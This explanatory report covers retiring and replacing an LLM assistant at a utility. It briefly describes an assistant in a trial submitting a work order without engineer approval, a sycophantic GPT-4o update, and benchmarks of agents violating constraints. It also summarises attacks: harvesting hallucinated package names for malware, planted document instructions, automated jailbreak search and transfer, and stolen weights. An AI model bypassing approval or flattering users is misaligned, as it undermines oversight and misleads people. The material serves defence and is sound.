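A language model's training data ends at a fixed date, so some advice that was sound at release becomes dangerous later. Suppose an administrator at the utility asks the assistant which version of vLLM to install. A 2024 model can only name a version from 2024 or earlier. Every version before 0.22.0 has at least one known flaw, so any version the model could name is vulnerable. The model would give the same answer as when it was approved, when that answer was reasonable.

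Language models also sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. This only wastes the administrator's time until someone publishes malware under one of the invented names. An attacker can collect these names by downloading the same open-weight model and asking it hundreds of programming questions. A frozen model tends to repeat the same invented names, so other people using the same weights are likely to receive them too, and a recommendation that was once harmless can later lead someone to install malware.

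The utility's internal store of approved packages is a good defence against both problems, because an administrator can't install a package that isn't there. The company can also put its current list of approved versions in the document store to give the assistant newer information than its training data. But documents go out of date too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists stale documents among the weaknesses of systems that retrieve documents, and freshness checks among the defences. Each full test should include a few dozen questions whose correct answers have changed since 2024, and an engineer should update the expected answers each time.

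### Logs and warning signs

An operator can investigate a bad answer properly only if it can reconstruct what the model received. For each request, the utility should record:

- the time, the user's account and the exact question
- the documents that the search returned, with the hash of each revision
- the versions of the weights, serving software, harness, system prompt and filters
- the sampling settings and, if sampling is on, the random seed
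- the full answer, including any answer that a filter held back
- each filter's score and decision
- every tool call, with its inputs and result
- any correction or complaint from the engineer

At 1,000 questions a day and about 20 kilobytes per record, the logs take up around 7 gigabytes a year. Storing them is a minor concern compared with keeping them secret, because they will contain passages from confidential documents and show what each engineer didn't know. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat logs as a separate place where private data can leak, and list misuse of logs among the risks from insiders. The people who run the assistant shouldn't be able to edit its logs, and only a few people should be able to read them in full.

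The company can then look for patterns that a single answer would not reveal:

| Sign | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| One account sends many versions of nearly the same question | Someone is searching for a jailbreak | Ask the account's owner, and limit the account |
| The filter holds several answers that all draw on one supplier's documents | Planted instructions | Quarantine that supplier's documents |
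| An answer contains a link or command that appears in no approved procedure | Planted instructions or a backdoor | Replay the request without the retrieved documents |
| The search finds nothing for a growing share of questions | Drift in what engineers ask | Read a sample of the failed searches |
| Engineers correct more answers, but the stored answers still match | Drift, or outdated documents | Grade recent questions by equipment type |
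| The stored answers change, but the hashes of the weights match | A new setting, adapter or software version, or a memory fault | Compare the settings with the approved record, then reload the model |
| A hosted model's refusals or answer lengths change overnight | The provider changed a filter or the model | Repeat the stored prompts, then ask the provider |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. An engineer who sends 30 versions of the same question may be getting poor answers, and a week of storms will change what everyone asks about. The company can use its logs to help distinguish these cases from attacks. If it suspects that someone planted a line in a document, for example, it can replay the request on the same snapshot with and without that document, keeping sampling off and everything else the same. If a missing lockout step reappears when the document is removed, that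 is strong evidence that the document caused the omission. The company can run this comparison years later if it has kept the old revision of the document and the software that produced the answer.

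## Deciding when to retire a model

The utility can replay an old request for as long as it keeps the files and a machine that runs them. A company that uses a provider's snapshot loses that ability when the provider withdraws the model, and it has little say in the date. Anthropic retires old models to make room for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*, so a retirement date mostly reflects the provider's need for computers and is little evidence of whether the model is still safe to use. The utility has to choose a retirement date itself.

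### Notice periods

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and lately it has given little more. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 61 days' notice and was retired on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after the date in its full model name. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 3 customers over six months' notice. It also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, usually a year after release. A model may stay active after that date. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its date on 15 October 2026 and was still active after Sonnet 4.5 was retired.

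OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants and image generators, but it may give only two weeks for models with "preview" in their names. It can move faster if safety or compliance requires it. GPT-5 customers got six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. Customers of two GPT-4o snapshots got only three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. These snapshots appear to be generally available models, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its list. Customers who fine-tuned either snapshot lose their fine-tuned versions on the same day. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that programs can read, so customers can check them every night.

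Google's *Gemini deprecations* sets no minimum period. It lists the earliest date on which Google might shut down each model, and Google promises to announce the exact date in advance. On 18 February 2026, Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June, which gave customers 103 days' notice.

Gemini 2.5's retirement was less predictable. In June, Google listed 16 October 2026 as the earliest retirement date for the Pro and Flash versions. On 18 September, it limited both to existing users but said that they were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, dates that notice to 2 November and says that both models would no longer be available under their own names from 1 December. TecAdmin (2026), a calendar compiled from the providers' pages, gives the same date.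 A customer who relied on the September message therefore had 29 days to prepare.

The company that hosts a model may set different retirement dates from the company that made it. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Claude models on Amazon Bedrock or on the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service. Under the Gemini rules in Google Cloud's *Model versions*, Google blocks new access one month before retirement. DigitalOcean, a smaller hosting company, gives 14 days' notice by email. A customer's inventory should therefore record the platform as well as the snapshot, and notices should go to a shared mailbox because one employee could be on holiday for the full 14 days.

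Providers can also remove a setting while keeping the model available. Anthropic removed the parameters that control random sampling from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include them now return an error. Some of its newer models had already rejected non-default values. Customers who turned off random sampling to make test results comparable will instead have to repeat each question more often.

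### Requests that go to another model

After a provider withdraws a model, requests for it either fail or go to a different model. Anthropic, OpenAI and DigitalOcean let them fail. Google let requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash fail, but on 8 October 2026 it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its release notes the same day, when Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks.

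Cloudflare, which runs other developers' models for its customers, announced in *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* that requests for Kimi K2.5 would go automatically to Kimi K2.6 from 30 May 2026, at a higher price. It had first planned the change for 10 May, and the delay gave customers 20 more days to check whether the new model suited them.

The same notice listed 17 other models with no successor, including Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024 with as many parameters as the utility's. If the utility had rented that model from Cloudflare, it would have had to find another host or run the weights itself. A customer of a closed model can't run the weights itself, but another platform that offers the model may keep it available longer.

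| Provider and model | Notice | Later requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 days | Fail |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 6 months | Fail |
| OpenAI, two GPT-4o snapshots | 3 months | Fail |
| Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 103 days | Fail |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Cloudflare, Kimi K2.5 | Extended by 20 days | Go to Kimi K2.6 |

Redirection suits a customer whose chatbot recommends films. For a company like the utility, it is worse than an error message. Everyone notices an error message within minutes, but after a redirection engineers would go on asking about valves and a model that nobody at the company had tested would answer them. Some redirected requests could also fail. Releasebot lists several incompatible changes for customers whom Google moved from Gemini 2.5, including the removal of the sampling settings.

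A customer can make requests fail instead of being redirected to another model by entering the withdrawal date in its harness, which then stops sending requests the day before and shows users the reason. If the provider reports which model produced each answer, the harness can also reject answers from models that aren't on the approved list. That check would have helped with Gemini 3.7 Flash, because a customer who relied on the release notes had no date to enter.

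### GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users resisting a withdrawal. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, and many people had built habits around it, and sometimes something closer to a friendship. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reconstructs most of the chronology, and OpenAI's own notices supply the later dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
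| April 2025 | OpenAI reverses an update that made the model too flattering |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restores it after users object |
| 27 September 2025 | OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirms that sensitive conversations may switch to another model, whichever one the user chose |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
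| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT for ordinary use |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI removes the alias chatgpt-4o-latest from its programming interface |
| 3 April 2026 | Business, enterprise and education customers lose GPT-4o in their custom assistants |
| 23 July 2026 | Shutdown date for several GPT-4o audio and search previews |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown date for the snapshots of August and November 2024 |

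The April 2026 date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the July date comes from an email that a member of OpenAI's developer forum copied into *Deprecation notice*.

The August removal coincided with the new model's launch and left users no time to adjust. OpenAI later acknowledged that some had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. In 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice, which was still short for a model people had used for almost two years. It has since allowed more time for less popular models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for May 2026 gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

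Most people who wanted to keep GPT-4o could not have kept the version they knew. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to the updated version in ChatGPT, and in March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated snapshot. Wu found that no such snapshot had appeared and that the latest dated snapshot was from November 2024. When OpenAI removed the alias, developers lost the later model and could use only older GPT-4o snapshots, which had different weights.

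There was also a serious argument for withdrawing GPT-4o sooner. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged him, and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI has denied responsibility in that case. Seven more lawsuits filed in California that November make related claims, including that the model reinforced users' delusions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a similar argument from a critic, who thought that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery and to mirroring users' emotions. He saw the campaign to save the model as further evidence of this, because he thought people resisted its removal as a result of how well it pleased them.

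That argument is hard to test, because people also campaign to save things that are good for them. Wu at least records what the campaigners said. She collected 61,846 original posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o, which 6,270 accounts published between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model then sorted the posts by their subject, the reasons they gave for keeping GPT-4o and the demands they made. Of the 57,419 posts with enough content to classify, 22,879 gave a reason, and a post could count under two:

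| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11.4% |

Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46.3 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42.1 percent called for it to restore or keep access. Another 11.6 percent asked for a fairer transition, with proper notice or better replacements. Only 3.5 percent asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, an arrangement the utility already has.

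The study can't show how many ChatGPT users felt this way, because everyone in it had used the campaign's hashtag. The average account posted almost ten times, so a few very active people could have shaped the percentages. Wu checked only the classification of reasons, for which the agreement between five language models and one human researcher was moderate to good. OpenAI also plans to shut down the 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o mini, the model used as the classifier, on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the classification through the standard interface. Anthropic lists this kind of loss to researchers among the downsides of retiring models.

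Users' reliance on a model is a good reason to give long notice and ask them what they would lose. It is a weaker reason to keep the model indefinitely, particularly if the reliance itself might be harmful. An operator that can't tell whether it is harmful could restrict the model while it investigates. OpenAI's withdrawal worked somewhat like this, since developers could still use the dated snapshots for months after ChatGPT users lost the model.

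### What the rules require

Neither US guidance nor EU law sets a date by which operators must retire an old model. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations have a procedure for decommissioning AI systems safely and make someone responsible for deactivating a system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use. It has no numerical thresholds, so each organisation has to decide what counts as a poor fit.

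The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) requires manufacturers of hardware and software products to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter, and to tell buyers when support will end. As adopted, these duties start on 11 December 2027 and generally don't cover products already on the market unless someone substantially modifies them. The Act should eventually give operators better end-of-support dates for devices with models inside and for commercial serving software. It is less clear that a file of weights counts as a product under the Act, and software shared freely outside any commercial activity is exempt. The duties fall on the manufacturer, so a buyer may keep using a product after support ends.

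Under the EU's AI Act (2024), developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The utility's 2024 model would be in this group if its developer offered it in the EU. Developers' duties mostly cover documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and they are lighter for many open models. They don't include repairing copies that people have already downloaded. The European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model, but that wouldn't remove the file from the utility's servers.

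The AI Act's section on high-risk systems comes closer to a retirement rule. Once that section applies, an operator that has reason to think such a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights will have to suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. High-risk systems include safety components used in supplying electricity, gas or water. An assistant that finds and summarises documents probably isn't a safety component, but the company's lawyers should check, and check again before the company lets the assistant prepare switching orders.

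### Thresholds for the utility

Since the rules leave the thresholds open, the utility should set its own before it needs them. A manager who has to decide during an incident, with engineers asking for their assistant back, will find it easy to conclude that the problem is tolerable. The six thresholds below are invented for the utility, and the last column gives the nearest published basis:

| Reason | Threshold | Response | Published basis |
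|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software past the end of security support | No supported version can run the weights | Restricted use, then planned retirement | RAND's target of seven days for critical updates, which unsupported software can't meet |
| A known attack that no affordable filter stops | After two weeks' work, more than 3 of 300 test attacks still succeed | Restricted use, then planned retirement | ETSI's requirement for a contingency plan, which sets no number |
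| A failed re-test | Fewer than 388 of 400 stored questions right, or fewer than 90 of 100 recent ones two months in a row | Restricted use until the cause is clear | NIST's recommendation on poor performance, which sets no number |
| More capability than the company approved | One forbidden action in 300 trials with a new tool | Immediate removal of the tool | None for operators |
| No staff able to test the model | The six-monthly test is more than 60 days late | Planned retirement | None |
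| No remaining need | Fewer than 20 questions a week for three months | Planned retirement | None |

The utility needs to define "affordable", or people could keep proposing new filters indefinitely. It could call a filter affordable if it blocks no more than 0.5 percent of ordinary questions, the limit managers have already set for filter updates, and costs less per year than the company would save by replacing the model.

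The re-test threshold allows for bad luck. An assistant that answers 93 percent of recent questions correctly over the long run will still score below 90 in about one month out of eleven. Two such months in a row would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. A missing lockout step needs a stricter rule, because one such answer could kill someone. If the assistant omits the step even once in any test, the company should stop it from summarising switching procedures that day, whatever its overall score.

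Problems caused by a new capability are the easiest to reverse. Suppose the utility tries a tool for drafting work orders, and in one of 300 trials the assistant finds a way to submit an order without an engineer's approval. The utility can remove the tool and keep using the assistant it already approved. It would need to retire the model only if it couldn't do without the tool and couldn't enforce the approval requirement in ordinary code.

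The staffing threshold is the one companies are most likely to cross without noticing, because the assistant gives the same answers after the engineer who wrote the 400 questions retires. But from then on, nobody can tell a harmless change from a dangerous one. A late test is a crude sign of this, but a company can spot it by checking the test schedule.

### Suspension, restriction and retirement

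Suspension means switching the assistant off within minutes, intending to switch it back on once the problem is solved. It is the right response when an attack is under way, or when someone finds a critical flaw in the serving software that an attacker can reach. A duty engineer should be able to order it without a meeting. While it is off, the engineers go back to searching the document store themselves, and the company should practise this once a year to check whether they still can.

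Customers sometimes lose access to a model before its scheduled shutdown, which serves as an unplanned drill. In a Google forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, developers reported an error message that the model was no longer available, although its listed shutdown date had not arrived. The model soon worked again, but products without a fallback were out of service until then.

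Restricted use keeps the parts of the service that the problem doesn't affect. The utility could have the assistant display switching procedures without summarising them, or search only documents written by the utility's own staff. Restrictions tend to become permanent because nobody urgently needs to review them, so each one should expire after, say, 90 days. The managers then have to lift it, renew it with a written reason, or set a retirement date.

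A planned retirement has a date, a budget and usually a replacement. It also gives people time to object, and some of their objections will be useful. For example, an engineer may be the only person who knows that a monthly safety report depends on the model.

### Reasons to keep an old model

The strongest reason to keep the utility's model is that people know its mistakes. Suppose it answers 388 of the 400 stored questions correctly and a newer model answers 392. The engineers already know about the old model's 12 errors and have learned to check those subjects. If the new model's eight errors are on other subjects, the engineers won't know to check them. Both models will also make errors that the 400 questions don't cover, and two years of daily use have probably revealed more of these for the old model than a few weeks of testing would for the new one.

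A replacement can also be worse at a particular task. In another Google forum thread, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer described a task that only an older preview model could do consistently. The developer wrote that Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90 percent of the time on it, citing thousands of logs. This is one customer's account, and the prompts may have suited the old model because the developer had written them for it. Still, a company with prompts of the same age could easily have the same problem.

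A replacement may give better answers and still be unusable because of where it processes data. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer who runs a family wellness application requires the model to process its data in Canada. The recommended replacements appeared to be available only through global, US or EU locations, which did not meet that requirement.

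An old model's limited ability can be a further advantage, because a newer model is more likely to carry out a complicated planted instruction. This matters little for the utility now, since its assistant can only search and answer. It would matter more if the company gave tools to the replacement.

These reasons are stronger for some old models than for others, and they tend to weaken with time. The engineers' knowledge of the model's mistakes loses value as the equipment changes, and as people rely on the assistant, fewer of them may remember how to find a procedure without it. A company that wants to keep an old model should be able to show a recent test and name someone who still wants it.

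### What keeping the model costs

The amounts and probabilities in this comparison are invented. The utility estimates that an incident involving the assistant, such as damaged equipment and a long outage, would cost 2 million. It puts the yearly chance of such an incident at 8 percent with the old model and 3 percent with a newer one.

| | Keep the 2024 model | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 8% of 2 million = 160,000 | 3% of 2 million = 60,000 |
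| Upkeep per year | 90,000 | 40,000 |
| Total per year | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| One-time cost of moving | None | 200,000 |

The old model costs more to maintain because its filters, tests and serving software need more attention. Replacing it saves 150,000 a year, so the move pays for itself in about 16 months:

payback in years = cost of moving / (upkeep saved + fall in yearly probability × loss)

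= 200,000 / (50,000 + 0.05 × 2,000,000) = 1.33

The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody at the company knows well:

| Changed assumption | Saving per year | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 | 16 months |
| An incident costs 500,000 | 75,000 | 32 months |
| The new model's risk is 6%, not 3% | 90,000 | 27 months |
| Restricted use cuts the old model's risk to 4% | 70,000 | 34 months |
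| Moving costs 300,000 | 150,000 | 24 months |

If the loss is 500,000, keeping the old model costs 130,000 a year and replacing it costs 55,000. The decision then depends on how long the replacement will last. Over three years, replacement would save only 25,000 in total, which is well within the error of the estimates.

In the fourth row, the assistant stops summarising switching procedures. This might remove much of the risk at almost no cost, which would leave a fairly weak financial case for replacing the model. The table doesn't include what the engineers would lose, so the managers should ask them before relying on that row.

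A replacement from a provider could also be a poor investment because the provider might retire it too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted about 14 months, and the utility needs 16 months to recover the cost of a move. If the replacement lasted no longer, the utility would have to start paying for the next move before it had recovered the cost of the first. Later moves should be cheaper because the tests and the procedure would already exist, but a newer open-weight model would let the utility choose when to make them.

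The loss of 160,000 a year is an average. In most years the company will lose nothing to an incident, and in a bad year it will lose 2 million. Over three years, the chance of at least one incident is about 22 percent with the old model and 9 percent with the new one. A company that couldn't survive a 2 million loss should give it more weight than the average does. The calculation also leaves out injuries, which is why the rule about a missing lockout step applies whatever the payback period.

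On the invented figures, the utility has no reason to suspend its assistant. Its serving software will receive security fixes until March 2027, and none of the six thresholds has been crossed. But if the managers believe the 2 million estimate, they should plan to retire the model during 2027 and start testing replacement candidates before the software support ends. If they find 500,000 more realistic, they could reasonably wait until the servers need replacing, as long as supported software can still run the weights. In either case, they should put a date in the inventory, where the entry for the weights is still "none published".

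## Moving to a replacement and storing or deleting the old weights

Once the managers have set a date, the utility can plan the move. It finds everything that uses the old model, tests possible replacements on real questions and attacks, runs the best one alongside the old model, and then switches. It keeps the option of switching back for a limited time, then revokes all access to the old model and decides whether to store or delete the old weights.

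### Migrations that start too late

Many developers replace a model only after it has been shut down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim found 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects and matched 5,139 of them to an official withdrawal. Two people read a sample of 300 and agreed that only 62 percent were real migrations, so Kim adjusted the results for false matches. Among models that had already been shut down, an estimated 82 percent of migrations came after the shutdown date. Half of the matched changes came more than 39 days after that date.

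Kim describes these applications as already failing, which is probably too strong. The readers classed 40 percent of the real migrations after a shutdown as repairs to a live product. Another 45 percent looked planned and mentioned no failure, and 14 percent tidied up lists of models. By that count, roughly a third of all migrations were late repairs. The search also missed projects that their owners abandoned, and changes whose descriptions didn't name the old model.

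Longer notice may help developers switch on time. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and 14 percent of the changes to replace it came late, compared with 79 to 98 percent for Anthropic models with 60 to 114 days' notice. But replacing the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead. One OpenAI preview model had six months' notice, and 97 percent of the changes to replace it were still late.

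The work involved depended mostly on the type of application:

| Type of application | Changes studied | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Document search | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

The utility's assistant belongs in the third row. About 94 percent of the changes edited source code, because developers had written the model's name there instead of in a settings file. Only 4.5 percent of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests.

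The most obvious failure was an error message that the model no longer existed. Sometimes the new model also rejected a setting that the old one had accepted. In 14 of 180 real migrations, the application hid the error from its users. One program for identifying dog breeds, for example, answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

### Finding every use of the old model

The inventory lists the assistant, but an engineer may also have written a script that sends fault reports to the same server. The utility should search its code for the server's address and the model's name. It should then check which accounts have connected over the past 13 months, because a shorter period could miss a report that someone runs once a year. The utility should also look for copies of the model in substations and on test machines.

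The team can then announce a one-hour shutdown of the old model and see what stops working. They should also check the programs that seem unaffected, because some may have failed without showing an error.

### Fine-tuned versions

When OpenAI retires a model, a company that fine-tuned it loses its own version too. The company has to train again on the successor, because its fine-tuning consists of adjustments to the old model's weights and can't be moved to the new one.

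Customers may not be able to train a replacement with the same provider. According to an email from OpenAI that a customer copied into the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. A customer who loses a fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14 January will by then be eight days too late to start training a replacement there.

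Microsoft retires fine-tuned models in two phases, ending new training first and use later. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Microsoft lists 31 March 2027 as the end of use, about 11 weeks after OpenAI's shutdown date. Customers of either company should keep their training examples and test results somewhere they control, because these will still be useful after the fine-tuned weights are gone. The utility has no fine-tuned version, but if it had trained an adapter, it could keep using the adapter for as long as it kept the base weights.

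### Average scores and single failures

In the earlier example, the newer model scored 392 out of 400 to the old model's 388, but missed eight questions that the old one got right. Its higher score is also weak evidence that it is better. There were 20 questions that only one of the models got right, and the new model got 12 of them. Two equally good models would split 20 such questions at least that unevenly about half the time.

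Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured the same effect in three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They put 900 public test questions to each model 50 times. A question counted as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. Four of the nine comparisons were:

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average, percentage points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
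|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |

All nine comparisons showed both improvements and declines. Asking each question only once would have missed many of them. A single answer from each model showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable declines. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models found fairly hard, so the rates may be lower for routine questions about transformers.

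Some of the failures were only in formatting. Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking tolerated small differences in layout. These differences could still matter to the utility, because the rule that checks for a missing lockout step might stop working if the new model numbers its steps differently.

Open-weight models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that 22.6 percent of individual judgements got worse when Qwen 3.0 replaced Qwen 2.5 for rating search results. The tasks and definitions differ from Xu and Wu's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

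The utility should therefore compare the models question by question. An engineer should review every question that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, and the utility should reject any candidate that fails a question on a switching procedure, whatever its average score.

### Choosing among candidates

Verint, which sells call-centre software, has published a method close to what the utility needs. Its system answers questions from documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month. When the system's model, Claude 3 Haiku, was nearing retirement, Casey, Roberts and colleagues tested 11 possible replacements that had passed the company's checks on privacy, licensing, cost and location (*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, 2026).

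They first dropped two models that couldn't reliably produce the required output format. They then compared the rest on correctness, response time and how often each gave an "I don't know" response, which they preferred to a wrong answer. Finally, they checked style, because customers shouldn't see phrases such as "according to my sources". They chose Qwen3-32B for most uses and Nova 2 Lite where the system had to process files. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and automatic tools for rewriting it gave mixed results.

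Casey and colleagues used a language model to judge correctness, so they first compared its verdicts with human ones. On their internal questions, their best judge accepted about 90.5 percent of right answers but also 37.5 percent of wrong ones. In a simplified form, the correction for such a judge is:

true difference in accuracy = measured difference / (0.905 − 0.375)

If the judge accepted 5 percentage points more of a candidate's answers, the real improvement would be about 9.4 points. Casey and colleagues used a fuller statistical method that also allows for uncertainty in the two acceptance rates. That uncertainty was large because people had checked so few answers. Another measure they tried accepted 81.0 percent of right answers and 81.2 percent of wrong ones, so it was useless for comparing models.

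Their six steps don't include a test against attacks, which the utility would have to add.

### Weaknesses that survive the move

The utility will naturally start by testing the new model with its old attacks. A good result could be badly misleading, because people developed those attacks against a different model.

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer between four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. Mitra used an automated search to develop jailbreaks against each generation, then replayed them on the others. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 produced a harmful answer from it 33.7 percent of the time, but attacks developed against the other generations did so only 4.5 to 6.7 percent of the time. An operator who only replayed old attacks would have underestimated Gemma 3's weakness by a factor of at least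 five.

Gemma 3 also did worse than its predecessor, Gemma 2, whose rate was 19.0 percent. Gemma 4 had the lowest average, at 12.3 percent. Gemma 3 did worse than both in every run, but three runs per model are too few for statistical significance. The models also differed in size, and a small language model judged the answers. A larger judge agreed with 34 of the 46 "harmful" verdicts it checked.

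A newer model can also break more rules when it works as an agent. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models in nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Violations fell in five families and rose in four, with the largest increases in Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9).

A replacement is most likely to share its predecessor's weaknesses if both come from the same pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. A developer can release an "improved" model by giving the same base model different final training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, created 150 small models to study this. They compared how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts:

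| What two models share | Correlation between their failures | How well one model's most effective prompts work on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% as often |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 93.1% as often |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% as often |

Changing only the order of the examples in the final training hardly affected which jailbreaks worked. A separate pretraining run made more difference, but prompts that were very effective on one model were still about 93 percent as effective on the other. These models had at most 1 billion parameters and very similar safety training, so models from different companies may have less in common.

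The two studies counted different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Mitra's. Chang and colleagues counted any coherent answer that wasn't a refusal, while Mitra also required it to be harmful. When Mitra counted all non-refusals, attacks from other generations worked 44 to 46 percent of the time on Gemma 3. Mitra also used a search that tailored attacks to one model, whereas Chang and colleagues used a fixed public collection. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly.

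The utility should therefore rerun its old attacks and also pay someone to develop new ones against the replacement. If two candidates are otherwise equal, the one from a separate pretraining run is probably safer against jailbreaks developed for the 2024 model. Planted lines will remain a threat with either candidate.

### Replacing a stolen model

Some researchers have tried to make successive models different from each other. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024), an attacker steals the weights of an image classifier and uses them to create images that fool it. The owner notices the theft and switches to a new version. The attacker can't see the new version, so the attack continues to work only if the same images fool it too.

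Ding and colleagues measured attack transferability, the share of images that fool the stolen version and also fool its replacement. They also considered repeated thefts, where the attacker can use every earlier version to attack the next.

The researchers made the versions different by adding computer-generated images to the training data. Each version learned different features from these images, none of which helped with the real task. The researchers trained 50 versions from scratch and repeatedly chose the one that best resisted attacks from all the earlier versions. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.1 to 91.4 percent.

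Attacks based on a single earlier version succeeded on average 19 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, 13 percent on images of skin cancer, and 2 percent on faces. An attacker with all seven earlier versions fooled the eighth CIFAR-10 version 75.2 percent of the time. A filter for attacks based on earlier versions cut this to 22.5 percent.

No company the size of the utility could train 50 language models of 70 billion parameters. The method also depends on the owner noticing the theft, and its percentages don't apply to jailbreaks because they come from tests of tiny changes to images. But the threat is relevant to the utility, because attackers can also download any replacement that the utility gets from a public site.

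### Running both models and switching

For several weeks, the utility can send every question to both models but show engineers only the old model's answer. The harness checks all of the new model's answers for missing lockout steps, and an engineer reads those that differ in substance from the old model's. If the answers differ on 4 percent of 1,000 daily questions, that is 40 comparisons a day, which might take one person most of a morning.

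Suppose the new model answers 200 questions a day about switching and omits no lockout steps in 40 days. After 8,000 clean answers, the highest plausible omission rate is about 3/8,000, or one in roughly 2,700 answers. At that rate, the assistant could omit a step about every 13 days, so the rule that checks for missing steps has to stay in place after the model is replaced.

The company should switch one team first, then everyone else a week later. It shouldn't change the search system or filters in the same week unless the new model requires it, because the engineers would struggle to tell which change caused a problem. However, the company has to train a new version of any probe that reads the model's internal calculations.

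### When the way back becomes a way in

Some failures will appear only once everyone is using the new model, so the utility needs a way to return to the old one. Leaving the old server running is the simplest way, but also the most dangerous. Administrators will install filter updates on the new system and may forget the old one, whose accounts and firewall rules still work. An intruder on an employee's laptop could then use the old assistant to search the same documents without the newer protections.

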